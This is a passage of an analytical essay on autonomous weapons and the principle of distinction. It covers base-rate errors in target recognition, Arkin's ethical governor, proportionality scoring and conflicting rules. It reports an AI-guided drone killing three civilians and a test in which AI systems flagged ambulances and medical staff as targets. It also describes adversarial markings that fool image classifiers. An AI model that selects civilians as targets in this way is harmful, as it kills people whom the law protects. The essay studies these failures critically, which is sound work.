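Planners who set Arkin's certainty threshold at 0.95 can expect at least 95 of every 100 people who pass it to be combatants only if the certainty score is an accurate probability for the place where the robot is operating.

Suppose 1,000 people are in a town and 10 of them are combatants. A detector flags 99 per cent of the combatants and wrongly flags 5 per cent of everyone else. On average, it will flag:

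- 9.9 combatants (99 per cent of 10);
- 49.5 civilians (5 per cent of 990).

Of the 59.4 people flagged, 9.9 are combatants, so five out of six are civilians. The detector finds nearly every combatant and clears 95 per cent of the civilians, but the town contains 99 civilians for every combatant, so the 5 per cent of civilians it wrongly flags outnumber the combatants it finds.

In symbols, let C mean that a person is a combatant and F that the detector has flagged that person. Bayes' theorem gives:

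P(C | F) = P(F | C)P(C) ÷ [P(F | C)P(C) + P(F | ¬C)P(¬C)]

= (0.99 × 0.01) ÷ [(0.99 × 0.01) + (0.05 × 0.99)] = 1/6

The 99 per cent figure is P(F | C), the chance that the detector flags a person who is a combatant. A commander needs P(C | F), the chance that a flagged person is a combatant. P(C | F) also depends on the base rate P(C), the proportion of combatants among the people present.

If the developers tested the same detector in a laboratory on equal numbers of combatants and civilians, P(C) would be 0.5, and P(C | F) would be 0.99 ÷ (0.99 + 0.05), or about 95 per cent. That figure would be correct for the laboratory test but not for the town. If the software attached it to everyone it flagged there, all of them would pass a threshold of 0.95, although each would have only a one-in-six chance of being a combatant. In a trench where 900 of the 1,000 people were combatants, a flagged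 person's chance of being a combatant would be over 99 per cent.

Planners could correct the scores for the expected base rate, but they would have to estimate it, and it might change within an hour when a market opens. They could also demand a better detector. For 95 per cent of the people flagged in this town to be combatants, while the detector still found 99 per cent of the combatants, engineers would have to reduce the share of civilians wrongly flagged from 5 per cent to about 0.05 per cent, or roughly one in 1,900.

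A second look, which Arkin and colleagues suggested, helps if it provides new information. If the errors in each look were independent, a person flagged twice would have an 80 per cent chance of being a combatant, and a person flagged three times about a 99 per cent chance. But if the detector misclassifies a farmer's hoe as a rifle, it will probably do so again in the next frame. Looking from another angle may correct the error, but a hundred more frames from the same angle may only raise the software's confidence score for the wrong label.

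### Launching a weapon that will make mistakes

*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* argues that commanders do not violate distinction merely by using a weapon they know will mistake some civilians for combatants, because distinction governs attacks, not each step a machine takes during one. Its example is an enemy command centre in a city, with five to ten civilians inside. A bomb would kill everyone in the building, while an armed drone would kill the soldiers and probably three to five civilians, because its software sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol.

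On this argument, the commander directs either weapon at the command centre, a military objective, and the civilian deaths are incidental in both cases. The drone "executes processes" and is not an agent that could attack anyone in the legal sense. If the bomb would be lawful, the drone must be too, and the duty to minimise civilian harm may require the commander to choose the drone.

The comparison with the bomb is persuasive, since it would be strange for the law to prefer ten dead civilians to four, but it depends on the commander having identified the command centre before the attack. A robot searching a town for fighters has no such building to attack, only the people its software selects. If five out of six of them are civilians, the commander can hardly claim to have directed the attack at a specific military objective. The argument also requires commanders to know roughly how often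 the weapon makes mistakes, and the town example shows how badly they could misjudge this from a laboratory figure.

### Arkin's assumption and Sharkey's objection

Arkin and colleagues assumed that perception systems would one day discriminate well enough for the governor to use their output. Marchant and colleagues, who include Arkin, support this assumption by arguing that robots may carry a wider range of sensors than soldiers can use and may combine reports from many sources faster. These advantages are plausible, but extra sensors will not help when the decision depends on a fact they cannot detect, such as whether a farmer belongs to a militia.

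Sharkey had been raising the problem since the time of the prototype. His *Weapons of Indiscriminate Lethality* (2009) named the failure to tell combatants from non-combatants as one of two main ethical concerns about robot weapons. His 2012 article identifies three things that robots lack. The first is adequate sensors, since theirs may detect a human being but reveal little more, particularly when people are moving or wounded. The second is a definition of a civilian that a program can apply. The third is the common sense and battlefield awareness that a soldier uses when sensors and definitions are not enough.

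His example is the Harpy, an Israeli munition that circles until it detects a radar signal, checks the signal against a database and dives at the radar if it is not friendly. It may identify the radar correctly but still be unable to distinguish one on an anti-aircraft station from one on the roof of a school.

Sharkey calls Arkin's governor a "back-end system" because it relies on information from perception systems that other people have yet to develop. This is accurate, and Arkin and colleagues said much the same. He overstates the point when he adds that the governor has no inference engine, since the prototype included a logic interpreter that applied the constraints to the evidence.

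He also borrows a useful test from the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who complained that researchers named parts of their programs after what they hoped the programs would do, such as UNDERSTAND. McDermott suggested using a name like G0034 instead and seeing whether readers were still convinced. If Arkin and colleagues had written G0034 instead of TargetDiscriminated, a reader would have to find out which process makes it true. In the demonstration, the simulator did this by supplying correctly identified enemies.

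### Target recognition in the field, 2025 to 2026

By 2026, armies were using software that recognised targets from the air. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* summarises a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington, based on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian military personnel and manufacturers. The range of automatic target recognition had grown from 300 metres to an average of one kilometre in combat, and two kilometres in good conditions. The software could identify tanks, artillery, other vehicles and infantry. Guidance software that took over for the last part of a drone's flight had raised hit rates from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent.

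Sharkey had expected limited visual discrimination, in narrow circumstances, within fifty years. For vehicles, at least, it arrived much sooner. But the figures from Ukraine cover only how far away software can recognise objects and how often drones hit them. To repeat the calculation for the town, a commander would need to know how often the software classifies a civilian as a soldier. Recognising infantry is also easier than recognising people who may lawfully be attacked, because a soldier who is surrendering still looks like infantry but may not be attacked.

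In most of these attacks, a person chose the target and the software followed it. Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* reports that Ukraine's defence ministry ran tests in September 2026 in which drones had to lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it without the pilot touching the controls. The ministry said a human decides whether to use the technology.

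On 6 July 2026, Russian operators attacked the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia with drones. According to Hindustan Times, which draws on an investigation by *The New York Times*, they sent about six towards a petrol station 14 kilometres from the front without selecting a target there. The drones had cameras but no radio link to an operator. One drone's software most likely chose the station's propane tanks, which its developers had trained it to recognise. The drone missed, hit the wall of an apartment building and killed three civilians. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) describes the targeting system as experimental.

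If this reconstruction is right, the software may have recognised the propane tanks correctly, and the deaths followed from a failure to hit them. But correct recognition would not have made the tanks a lawful target, because under Article 52(2) that depends on their military role at the time. A propane tank that fuels army vehicles looks the same as one that heats homes. International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* explains that developers typically train such systems on thousands of images to recognise broad categories, such as "military truck" or "person". Neither category is a legal one, since an army may have abandoned the truck and the person may be a civilian.

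GIGA (2026), a policy paper from a Hamburg research institute, makes the stronger claim that the autonomous weapons used in Ukraine, Gaza and Sudan cannot reliably distinguish civilians from combatants in complex urban areas. The hard cases make this plausible, but the claim groups together weapons with different degrees of autonomy.

A laboratory test in November 2026 suggested that newer and more general AI systems did not remove the problem. Vals AI, an American company, asked 14 systems to identify targets in an AI-generated picture. One prompt described a realistic scene with wounded people and medical staff, and another presented the picture as part of a computer game. Militarnyi's *AI Against the Rules of War* (2026) reports that leading systems flagged civilians, medical staff and ambulances as targets. A test on one artificial picture cannot provide an error rate for a weapon in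 the field, but the result is a warning to anyone who plans to replace hand-written categories with a general AI system, because ambulances and medical staff are among the easier cases in the law of distinction.

### Targeting weapons instead of people

John Canning, an engineer at the US Naval Surface Warfare Center in Dahlgren, Virginia, proposed changing the task to avoid the hardest cases. Canning (2009) recounts in *You've just been disarmed. Have a nice day!* that the center held a meeting in September 2003 on how to build armed robots that could decide for themselves when to fire, and invited government lawyers because of the legal issues. Keeping a human operator for each robot would avoid many of those issues but make large numbers of robots expensive and slow.

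Canning, in *A Concept of Operations for Armed Autonomous Systems*, summarised his answer as "Let the machines target other machines" and "Let men target men". An autonomous robot would attack only the enemy's weapons. When a force wanted to attack people, a human operator would take control. The proposal deliberately permits less than the law does:

| | The people are military objectives | The people are not military objectives |
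|---|---|---|
| **The object is a military objective** | The law allows attacks on both; the robot may target only the object | The law and the robot's rules allow an attack only on the object |
| **The object is not a military objective** | The law allows an attack on the people; the robot may target neither | Neither the law nor the robot's rules allow an attack |

Canning compared this to attacking an archer's bow or arrow instead of the archer. He pointed to weapons already in service, such as the Phalanx gun, which automatically shoots down missiles approaching a ship, and the CAPTOR mine, which released a torpedo when it detected a submarine but ignored surface ships. His robots would also warn enemy soldiers that their weapons were the target and use non-lethal devices to drive the soldiers away before destroying the weapons, so a soldier could survive by abandoning his weapon.

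In Arkin's formula, a rule against targeting people would be one more prohibition, which is true whenever the target is a person. The rule makes several of the hard cases easier. A fighter who lays down his rifle and walks away is no longer next to the target, which is the rifle, whether or not he has formally surrendered. The robot may not target the wounded soldier, however he moves. The civilian who fights by night is safe in the milking shed unless he has left a weapon there. Recognizing targets is also an easier engineering task, because a tank keeps its shape and a military radar emits a characteristic signal.

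The farmer's rifle may be his protection against thieves, in which case it is not a military objective, but a robot cannot determine this from a camera image. Even if the rifle were a lawful target, a robot with ordinary ammunition could not destroy it in his hands without a serious risk of killing him. Canning acknowledged that attacks on weapons might still kill people as a secondary consequence. Listing only a tank as the target does not make the crew inside it safer, and the commander must still weigh such deaths against the military advantage.

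Objects can also be ambiguous. The Harpy follows Canning's rule when it attacks a radar, even if the radar is on top of a school. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* warns that an anti-tank weapon may attack heavy construction vehicles if it operates near them. It describes such errors as fairly predictable, so commanders can avoid using the weapon where they expect construction work. Errors about people are harder to predict, because a map or a reconnaissance flight may show that there are excavators in an area but will not show which of its farmers are fighters.

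An enemy might also exploit the rule by tricking a robot into killing people it should not. Canning proposed recording the robot's sensor data before and during each engagement as evidence of the trick. The recording would help establish blame afterwards but would not prevent the deaths.

Some opponents of autonomous weapons draw a line similar to Canning's, but for different reasons. *The machines must not choose who dies* (2026), a post on the ICRC Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog, calls for a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons designed to target people and strictly limit the rest. Canning wanted to make autonomous weapons usable in large numbers, whereas the post is part of a case for disarmament. Their agreement on excluding people as targets suggests that this limit is easier to defend than most, though Canning and these opponents would disagree about how freely armies should use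 the weapons it allows.

### A governor that only recognises protected things

In *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, Galliott and Scholz (2018) narrowed the task in another way. They describe Arkin's governor as the most advanced prototype of "maximally-just" AI, which is meant to work out everything that is ethically permissible. They recommend a "minimally-just" form that would only avert attacks on protected symbols, protected sites and people signalling surrender. People would select the target through the usual military process, outside the weapon, and the weapon would abort the attack if it found something protected that they had not expected.

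The weapon may strike only if a human has ordered the attack (O) and the weapon has not detected an unexpected protected object or signal (¬U). Arkin's formula also requires the software to establish that the target is a combatant, that an obligation applies and that the expected harm is acceptable. Galliott and Scholz leave those judgments to people.

This makes the perception task much easier. Armies and aid organisations use the red cross so that others will recognise it from a distance. Engineers can load the coordinates of known hospitals, schools and religious sites into the weapon before launch. Galliott and Scholz mention beacons as well as visible signals for surrender, and a missile could detect a radio signal more reliably than raised hands. They also suggest adding the software to existing guided weapons, so that a missile heading for a warehouse could turn away if its camera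 detected a red cross on the roof.

Mistakes also have different consequences in the two designs. If Arkin's robot wrongly classifies a civilian as a combatant, it may start an attack that no human would have ordered. If a minimally-just weapon fails to detect a red cross, the attack goes ahead as it would have without the software. A false alarm prevents a strike on a lawful target. The software can therefore only reduce the number of attacks, unless commanders check their targets less carefully because they trust the weapon to catch their errors.

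Base rates still matter, because unexpected protected objects should be rare. Suppose that one strike in 1,000 would hit such an object, and that the software detects 99 per cent of them but raises a false alarm in 5 per cent of the other strikes. It would abort about 50 lawful strikes for every wrongful one it stopped. That may be a good exchange from a humanitarian point of view, but commanders who lost 50 targets might have the software switched off. Engineers would therefore have to make false alarms rare for the protection to last.

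Enemies could also try to deceive the weapon by painting a red cross on an ammunition store. This would be perfidy, a violation of Article 37 of Protocol I, but it might save the ammunition. Galliott and Scholz reply that a force could check suspicious sites with the Red Cross. Once the force knew that the emblem was false, the emblem would no longer be unexpected, and the weapon could proceed. The software therefore protects a hospital that commanders have overlooked, but not one that they know about and decide to attack, because its red cross is no longer unexpected either.

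A more technical form of deception uses markings that people do not notice but that mislead image-recognition software. Galliott and Scholz describe an experiment in which researchers put marks resembling ordinary wear on a stop sign, and a classifier labelled it as a 45-mph speed limit sign every time. A second group found that detectors still recognised the altered signs as stop signs. The first experiment had used a classifier on cropped images, whereas a detector has to find the sign in a whole scene, as a weapon would. Galliott and Scholz think it would be difficult to fool a detector from every angle, at every range and in all light, but they call for more research. They also want the software and training images published so that others can find weaknesses before an enemy does.

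The largest remaining gap concerns civilians who have no emblem and are not in a listed building. Suppose an intelligence officer mistakes a farmer for a militia commander and orders a strike on him in his field. The farmer does not know he is under attack, so he has no reason to surrender. A minimally-just weapon would detect no emblem, listed building or surrender, so it would not abort the strike.

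## Proportionality, conflicting rules and unforeseen cases

A robot could not apply the rule of proportionality until somebody decided how much civilian harm a given target justified. Its designers would also have to decide what it should do when two of its rules conflicted or when no rule fitted the case. These decisions would be necessary even if the robot never mistook a civilian for a fighter and knew who was in each building and what each of its weapons would do to them.

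### No common unit for harm and advantage

Protocol I gives no formula for weighing civilian harm against military advantage, but some attacks can be compared without one. Zurek, Kwik and van Engers (2023), in *Model of a military autonomous device following International Humanitarian Law*, point out that every commander would prefer five civilian deaths to ten. If A is the advantage expected from an attack and H the civilian harm, attack x is at least as good as attack y whenever A(x) ≥ A(y) and H(x) ≤ H(y). A program can check this easily, but the check gives no answer when x offers more advantage and also causes more harm. It also never shows whether x is lawful, because proportionality sets a limit on each attack separately.

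According to Zurek and colleagues, equally reasonable commanders could disagree about whether to attack an enemy high command meeting in a hotel with civilians inside, or in a museum full of art. The legal standard is the value that a reasonable attacker in similar circumstances would place on the harm and the advantage. Commanders have acted lawfully if they can show what they expected the attack to achieve and destroy, and if their balancing was not unreasonable. The law therefore accepts a range of answers, and no treaty defines where that range begins or ends, but a program needs a definite limit.

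The treaty's proportionality rule does not specify how much civilian harm is excessive. *ARMOR 2025* (2026), a set of questions for language models on military law and doctrine, describes a target whose destruction would probably cause 15 civilian casualties and bring a "significant" advantage. The correct answer is that the attack may proceed only if the harm is not excessive and the unit takes feasible precautions. A model can give this answer without being able to tell whether 15 casualties are too many. Researchers who need a specific limit have to look outside the treaty. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), a benchmark of how language models choose targets, draws on military practice for its thresholds of acceptable civilian harm.

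### A priority that somebody typed in

Arkin's table forbids medium collateral damage for a target at priority level 2 and permits it for one at level 3. In the convoy demonstration, the planners had set the priority at 2, and the software rejected every bomb position that would have damaged the crowded apartment building. If that damage counts as medium, setting the priority at 3 would have made the harm check accept such a position, with nothing else changed. The program would have applied its table correctly in both cases. The person who set the priority before takeoff decided how much harm to the families in the building was acceptable.

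Somebody has to make this judgement, but the planner had no definition to follow. Arkin and colleagues do not say what makes a target level 3, and planners must also choose the boundaries between low, medium and high damage. If they put the upper limit of low damage at five deaths, the robot may attack a level-2 target when it expects five deaths but not when it expects six. A planner who wanted a particular strike could raise the target's priority or move the boundary, and either change would look like routine data entry.

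The prototype's measure of harm, "carnage", also differs from the legal one because it includes casualties among enemy soldiers. Proportionality covers only harm to civilians and civilian objects. A lawful attack on a full barracks could therefore fail the prototype's check because of the number of soldiers it would kill.

The table also sets limits for each attack separately. If low damage means up to two deaths, an aircraft that attacks ten level-2 convoys may kill 20 civilians without exceeding any limit. Lin and colleagues describe a related weakness in Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to harm a human being. A criminal could have one robot place dynamite, another attach a cord and a third light it, and none would have enough information to recognise the crime. Several governed aircraft over one town could similarly combine, by accident, to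 cause harm that none of them had enough information to recognise.

### Advantage depends on the wider operation

Suppose an enemy army can cross a river by either of two bridges. Destroying one gains little, because the traffic moves to the other, but destroying both cuts the army off. With V for advantage and invented numbers:

V(north bridge) = 1, V(south bridge) = 1, V(both) = 10

Destroying the south bridge is worth 1 while the north bridge stands and 9 once the north bridge has fallen, even though the south bridge itself is unchanged. If the commander plans to use the south bridge next week, destroying it may have negative value. A robot with perfect sensors could count every lorry on the south bridge without knowing the state of the north bridge or the commander's plans.

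When the United Kingdom ratified Protocol I, it declared that it would judge the advantage of an attack as a whole, not of isolated parts, and several other states take the same view. A robot following this rule would need an up-to-date copy of the operation's plan. The planners of Arkin's demonstration set one priority for the small enemy units in the mission area. If the north bridge fell an hour into a flight, somebody would have to change the south bridge's priority before the robot could apply the rule properly.

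Article 57's duty to minimise civilian harm also requires comparing possible attacks, which a governor cannot do if it only permits or blocks one proposal. Arkin's prototype generated alternatives, but its published search stops at the first acceptable weapon.

### A formal model of the targeting process

Zurek and colleagues designed a framework that compares all the available attacks. Kwik, Zurek and van Engers, in *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices*, had already proposed combining explicit rules with machine learning. The 2023 version takes its structure from NATO's standard targeting procedure, which has six stages:

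1. **Goal analysis.** The commander sets objectives, which the framework turns into minimum scores for values such as ground gained or disruption of the enemy.
2. **Target analysis.** The software lists the possible attacks, each a combination of target, weapon, ammunition and delivery method, and removes any aimed at protected people or objects. It then predicts the results of the rest and scores them for military advantage and civilian welfare. If several targets offer a comparable advantage, it keeps the one with the least civilian harm, as Article 57(3) requires.
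3. **Capability analysis.** It tests the attacks for proportionality and for minimal harm, and removes any that use forbidden weapons or miss the commander's minimum scores.
4. **Capability assignment.** It ranks the remaining attacks by military advantage. If none remain, it does not attack.
5. **Execution.** It repeats the tests up to the moment of attack, in case the situation has changed.
6. **Assessment.** The force examines the effects, looks for violations and may assign responsibility.

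Because results are uncertain, the software works with expected scores. If Pr(r | s, d) is the probability of result r when the device carries out attack d in situation s, and v(r) is the score of that result, the expected score is:

E(v) = Σ Pr(r | s, d) × v(r)

The proportionality test, as Zurek and colleagues explain it in words, amounts to H(d) ≤ p × A(d). Here H and A are the expected harm and advantage, and the coefficient p marks the point at which harm becomes excessive. Some invented scores show how much depends on p:

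| Possible attack | Advantage | Civilian harm | Harm ÷ advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy bomb on a headquarters | 10 | 8 | 0.80 |
| Small missile on the same headquarters | 6 | 2 | 0.33 |
| Small missile on a staff car | 4 | 1 | 0.25 |

With p at 1, all three attacks are proportionate. At 0.5 the bomb is no longer proportionate, at 0.3 only the attack on the staff car is, and at 0.2 the device may not attack at all. The framework contains no method for finding the right value of p, so the planner's choice between 2 and 3 has become a choice of p. However, a lawyer can find and question a single coefficient more easily than a priority for every target.

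The minimisation test selects the attack with the most advantage for each unit of harm, here the one on the staff car. But suppose the commander requires an advantage of at least 5 and p is 0.5. The attack on the staff car then fails the commander's requirement, the missile attack on the headquarters fails the minimisation test, and the bomb fails both minimisation and proportionality. No attack remains, although the missile attack is proportionate and achieves the goal with less harm than the bomb. This happens because the published test compares each attack with every other, including those too weak to be useful. Engineers could avoid this by applying the minimisation test last, only to attacks that have passed all the other tests.

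The Article 57(3) test has a smaller problem of the same kind. Its formula treats two advantages as comparable only when they are equal, so it would not compare a target scoring 6.0 with one scoring 6.1. Somebody would have to decide how large a difference to allow.

A working version would therefore need people to supply at least:

- the coefficient p;
- the minimum scores that express the commander's goals;
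- the probability below which a result is too unlikely to count;
- the scoring functions that turn predicted results into amounts of advantage and harm.

The probability cut-off can decide a case. A 1 per cent chance of exploding a hidden ammunition store and killing 500 people adds five expected deaths, but a cut-off of 2 per cent would exclude them from the calculation.

Zurek and colleagues consider the scoring functions the main difficulty, more so than the reasoning or the balancing. One way to obtain them is to write a formula based on the weapon and the numbers of soldiers, civilians and buildings. Another is to have people score many example results and train a program to predict their scores. If half the scorers thought the museum worth more than the lives in the hotel and half thought it worth less, the program might predict a value in the middle that none of them held. A commander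 could also do the scoring directly and leave only the legal tests to the machine. Zurek and colleagues note that every method involves human judgement, but they leave open whether scores people gave months earlier count as human control of the attack.

The framework is presented as a structure for discussion and assumes that several hard components, including the one that recognises lawful targets, already work. It therefore does little to refute the conclusion in Nallur's *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) that no known ethical governor could make the inference needed to judge proportionality.

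*Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations* (2025) simulated a human operator and an AI system assessing proportionality together, with starting values of 0.50 for the human and 0.40 for the AI. The simulation began with a lawful balance, but under high uncertainty military advantage fell sharply below zero while collateral damage stayed high. Advantage fell partly because the model ties it to the authority delegated within the team. In law, the advantage of attacking a bridge, for example, depends on what the attack does to the enemy, not on how much authority the AI has. The result therefore reflects the model's equations more than how such teams would perform.

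Commanders could instead keep the judgement. *The Principle of Humanity in Conflict*, from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), reports the view that commanders would remain responsible for proportionality because they decide when to use autonomous weapons and which kinds. This works well if the commander knows the target and the surroundings before launch. On a long search for targets, the commander would have to approve a limit for attacks that nobody has yet seen, so the table would be needed again.

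### When an order to fire meets an order not to

An enemy mortar 150 metres from a hospital has pinned down eight friendly soldiers. A robot overhead has a missile small enough to destroy the mortar without harming the hospital or anyone near it. The robot's mission orders require it to attack any weapon firing on friendly troops, but they also prohibit all fire within 200 metres of a hospital.

In deontic logic, the orders amount to both O(fire) and O(¬fire), an obligation to fire and an obligation not to fire. The standard system treats this as a contradiction, and in classical logic any statement follows from a contradiction, so a program that reasoned this way could also derive an obligation to bomb the hospital. According to Nallur, the builders of early rule-based governors in formal logic found that even simple contradictions made it hard to guarantee the system's behaviour.

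Prohibitions on firing can't conflict with one another, because holding fire satisfies them all. Conflicts can arise when a rule requires action. For example, a robot that must warn civilians by loudspeaker but also has orders to stay silent will break a rule whatever it does.

Arkin's governor gives prohibitions a fixed priority, so the robot holds fire and the mortar keeps shelling. The method is predictable and needs no further judgement. When the prohibition comes from the laws of war, holding fire is also legally correct. But the 200-metre zone is only an order, and on these facts the law would allow the missile strike. The soldiers may die because of a safety margin that their commander might have waived. An enemy who noticed the pattern would also have a reason to put more mortars beside hospitals, which would endanger the patients.

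Designers could instead rank the rules, with the laws of war first, the protection of troops under fire second and buffer zones third. The robot would then fire the missile, but a bomb that would wreck the hospital would still be forbidden. However, a ranking does not account for how much harm or benefit is at stake. It would let the robot fire inside the buffer zone to save one soldier from a minor wound, even if the shot would destroy the hospital's emergency generator shed, so long as the harm check rated the damage low.

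A ranking also cannot settle a conflict between two applications of the same rule. Asimov ranked his laws, but Lin and colleagues note that his stories still involve deadlocks, such as when two people give a robot conflicting orders or when protecting one person might harm others. If mortars were shelling two squads and the robot had one missile left, its duty to protect one squad would conflict with its duty to protect the other. Lin and colleagues ask whether designers should treat rules as guidelines for the robot to weigh, but they warn that this might permit behaviour that should stay forbidden. Weighing would also again require an exchange rate that is missing, this time between soldiers and patients.

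The robot could refer the conflict to a human, who might know that the hospital had moved its patients out that morning. Referral takes time and requires a working radio link. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that an autonomous military system may act without communications or faster than a commander can intervene. If the mortar fires ten rounds a minute and an answer takes three minutes, 30 rounds land before the robot can act. Arkin's override procedure would be slower, because two people have to authorise a forbidden shot. An officer supervising 20 robots that each referred six questions an hour would have 30 seconds for each question.

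Designers must also decide what the robot does if nobody answers a referral, so they still need a fixed priority as a fallback. A sensible arrangement would keep the legal prohibitions absolute, have commanders rank their own orders before the mission, and have the robot refer any remaining conflicts to a person when there is time. This would not resolve the case of the two squads and the single missile if the radio failed.

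### Words that do not settle the case

Legal philosophers use the term "open texture" for the way a rule's words can leave a new case undecided. H. L. A. Hart's example is a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule plainly covers a car, but the word "vehicle" alone does not settle whether it covers roller skates or a toy car. Someone has to decide, usually by considering what the rule is for.

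The laws of war also leave some unforeseen cases undecided. Suppose a civilian sees a missile pass over her house and reports its direction through a telephone app, which sends the information to an air-defence unit. The drafters of Protocol I in 1977 could not have foreseen this case. Even if a robot had a perfect record of what she saw, what she typed and who received it, the word "direct" in "direct part in hostilities" would not determine whether she had lost her protection from attack, so better perception would not resolve the question.

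MacIntosh (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and the Nature of Law and Morality*, argues that machines are well suited to applying law. He thinks perception is the hardest thing to automate and applying rules is easier. Software can find errors in a tax return once someone has entered the figures, and it is free of the bias and fatigue that affect human judges and police. Tax is a favourable example, however, because both the income and the tax are amounts of money.

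MacIntosh concedes that his view may depend on what law is. On what he calls the rote conception, law consists of unambiguous rules that officials apply literally. On the deliberation conception, people argue about what ambiguous rules mean and whether they apply to a given case. He thinks law is easier to automate on the rote conception, but that machines could handle simple matters such as parking fines on either conception. The laws of war seem to contain both kinds of rule. A ban on a particular type of ammunition can be applied almost as literally as a parking rule, but people can argue about what "excessive" and "direct" mean.

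### Does silence mean permission?

A governor needs a default for cases its rules do not mention. An open default permits the robot to do anything that no rule prohibits, while a closed default permits only what some rule authorises.

Under Protocol I, an act is not permitted merely because no treaty forbids it. Article 1(2), a version of the Martens clause, keeps people in cases that no treaty covers under the protection of custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". An engineer could not write any of these as a condition like TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark, but a closed default, which forbids force unless a rule permits it, at least errs toward protecting people.

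Arkin's governor forbids lethal force by default, but this protects people in unforeseen cases only if the obligations to fire are narrow. The order to engage enemy convoys would cover a convoy towing a tanker of chlorine through a town. The prototype estimates harm from the blast radii of its weapons and has no figures for a cloud of gas. Even a robot that correctly identified the chlorine might find no prohibition that applied, calculate little damage and fire.

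The governor allows all non-lethal actions by default, so no constraint would apply if the robot parked across the only road to a hospital. But forbidding every movement unless a rule permitted it would make the robot nearly useless. Its designers would therefore have to list the non-lethal harms that mattered, and they would probably miss some.

### Rules, learning and mixtures of the two

In 2008, Lin and colleagues considered whether robots could cope with such cases if engineers built their morality differently. They begin with robots in very limited settings, whose designers can foresee every option and program a suitable response. Such a robot doesn't need to evaluate anything, and the people who design and deploy it entirely determine its conduct. They call this "operational morality". It is no longer enough when robots become more autonomous, enter settings nobody anticipated or become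 too complex for engineers to predict. Robots would then need "functional morality", the capacity to assess moral considerations and respond to them.

A top-down approach turns a theory or a set of rules into software. Its criteria are explicit, but they tend to be either so vague that people can dispute how to apply them or so rigid that they fail in new circumstances. For example, a robot that must prevent harm would need to know a good deal about people to distinguish a surgeon holding a knife over a wounded soldier from an attacker. A single instruction to produce the best consequences does not avoid the problem, because no computer can calculate all the effects of an action. Lin and colleagues add that military officers already know their rules of engagement cannot cover everything and leave the rest to the soldier's judgement.

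In a bottom-up approach, the robot learns from experience, or engineers select the best performers from many versions. The resulting robot can respond to cases that nobody listed. Designers still have to define what they reward, and they cannot apply "survival of the most moral" without a measure of morality. Lin and colleagues also find that such systems work best with one clear goal, whereas a soldier has several. They expected machine learning to remain rudimentary for the immediate future. That prediction is out of date, since developers now test language models on questions of military law, but people still have to decide which answers count as right, even for a more capable system.

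They consider a hybrid of principles and learning the most promising approach. It is meant to give the robot something like the virtues of a good soldier, who is fierce towards enemies, helpful to allies and able to tell them apart even in unforeseen situations. They reject a design that is simply kind to everyone, because a military robot must be able to kill. The proposal describes the intended robot better than it explains how to build one.

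A more modest hybrid puts a rule-based governor on top of a learned controller. The controller can suggest a response to a new situation, and the governor can block it if it breaks a rule. But when no rule covers the situation and the default is to permit the action, the learned controller decides alone, so the governor helps least in unforeseen cases.

### Can anyone write moral judgement down?

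The philosophers Purves, Jenkins and Strawser argue that no improvement in programming would solve the problem. *Should we stop killer robots* (2015), a post on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, sets out the core of their argument, which, with its background assumption about war, runs:

1. A machine can exercise moral judgement only if somebody can codify that judgement, meaning reduce it to a complete list of principles.
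2. Nobody can codify moral judgement.
3. Autonomous weapons therefore cannot exercise moral judgement.
4. Those who make decisions to kill in war must be able to exercise it.
5. Autonomous weapons should therefore not make such decisions.

The first premise rests on the view that a computer can only follow step-by-step instructions. Purves and colleagues base the second on the work of philosophers such as John McDowell, who argued in 1979 that applying any moral code mechanically, however subtle the code, would seem wrong in some cases. Jonathan Dancy goes further and holds that moral judgement does not depend on general principles at all. Purves and colleagues want an objection that would remain valid however good the technology became, so both premises have to be true in principle.

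The blog post finds both premises uncertain. A machine that learns from examples can form its own generalisations without anyone writing down a complete list of principles. Engineers might also one day copy the workings of a human brain. These possibilities weaken the first premise, though they don't show that a machine trained on examples would exercise judgement instead of imitating it. The second premise is plausible but hard to prove to someone who disagrees, which matters if the aim is to persuade governments to give up a weapon.

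A defender of governors can accept both premises and dispute the fourth, because a governor only has to be stricter than the law, not reproduce a good soldier's judgement. Every attack it permits must be lawful, but it can forbid many lawful attacks. For example, it might permit attacks only on tanks in open desert with no civilian within two kilometres. In the same way, a manufacturer can print a dose on a medicine packet that is safe for most adults, even though no doctor could write a rule that gives the best dose for every patient. Galliott and Scholz's proposal for a weapon that can only abort attacks rests on a similar idea.

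McDowell's point applies even to such a narrow rule, since the tank's crew may have agreed by radio to surrender. But exceptions should be much rarer than in a town. Designers could reduce them further by tightening the rule, and when an attack can wait, the only harm from a mistaken refusal may be a missed target.

The reply works only if holding fire is acceptable, which is not always true. Suppose the mortar beside the hospital is shelling a shelter with 40 civilians inside. The missile would probably harm only the mortar's crew, and the law permits the strike. A governor with a 200-metre buffer is stricter than the law and blocks the strike, even though not firing may be morally unacceptable here. Every prohibition the designers add to protect civilians makes the robot more likely to leave these 40 without help.

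Being stricter is therefore a better policy for some missions than for others. A robot searching for convoys can usually let a doubtful one pass, and a crewed aircraft may find it later. A robot that is a village's only defence has no cautious option, because firing and holding fire can both kill civilians. Its designers would have to decide which deaths to risk, and would again need the exchange rate that the treaty does not supply.

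## Testing and proving that a governor works

Even when designers have settled how their robot should weigh soldiers against patients, anyone who relies on its governor needs evidence for three separate claims:

- The code follows its constraints. Whenever the condition of a prohibition is true, the software blocks the action.
- The constraints express what people meant. A rule about cultural property covers the cases its authors wanted to cover, and no others.
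- The inputs are true. If the record states that a building is a warehouse, the building is a warehouse.

Arkin's simulated aircraft held its fire at the cemetery. This is some evidence that the code followed its constraints, but none that its inputs would be accurate in a real war.

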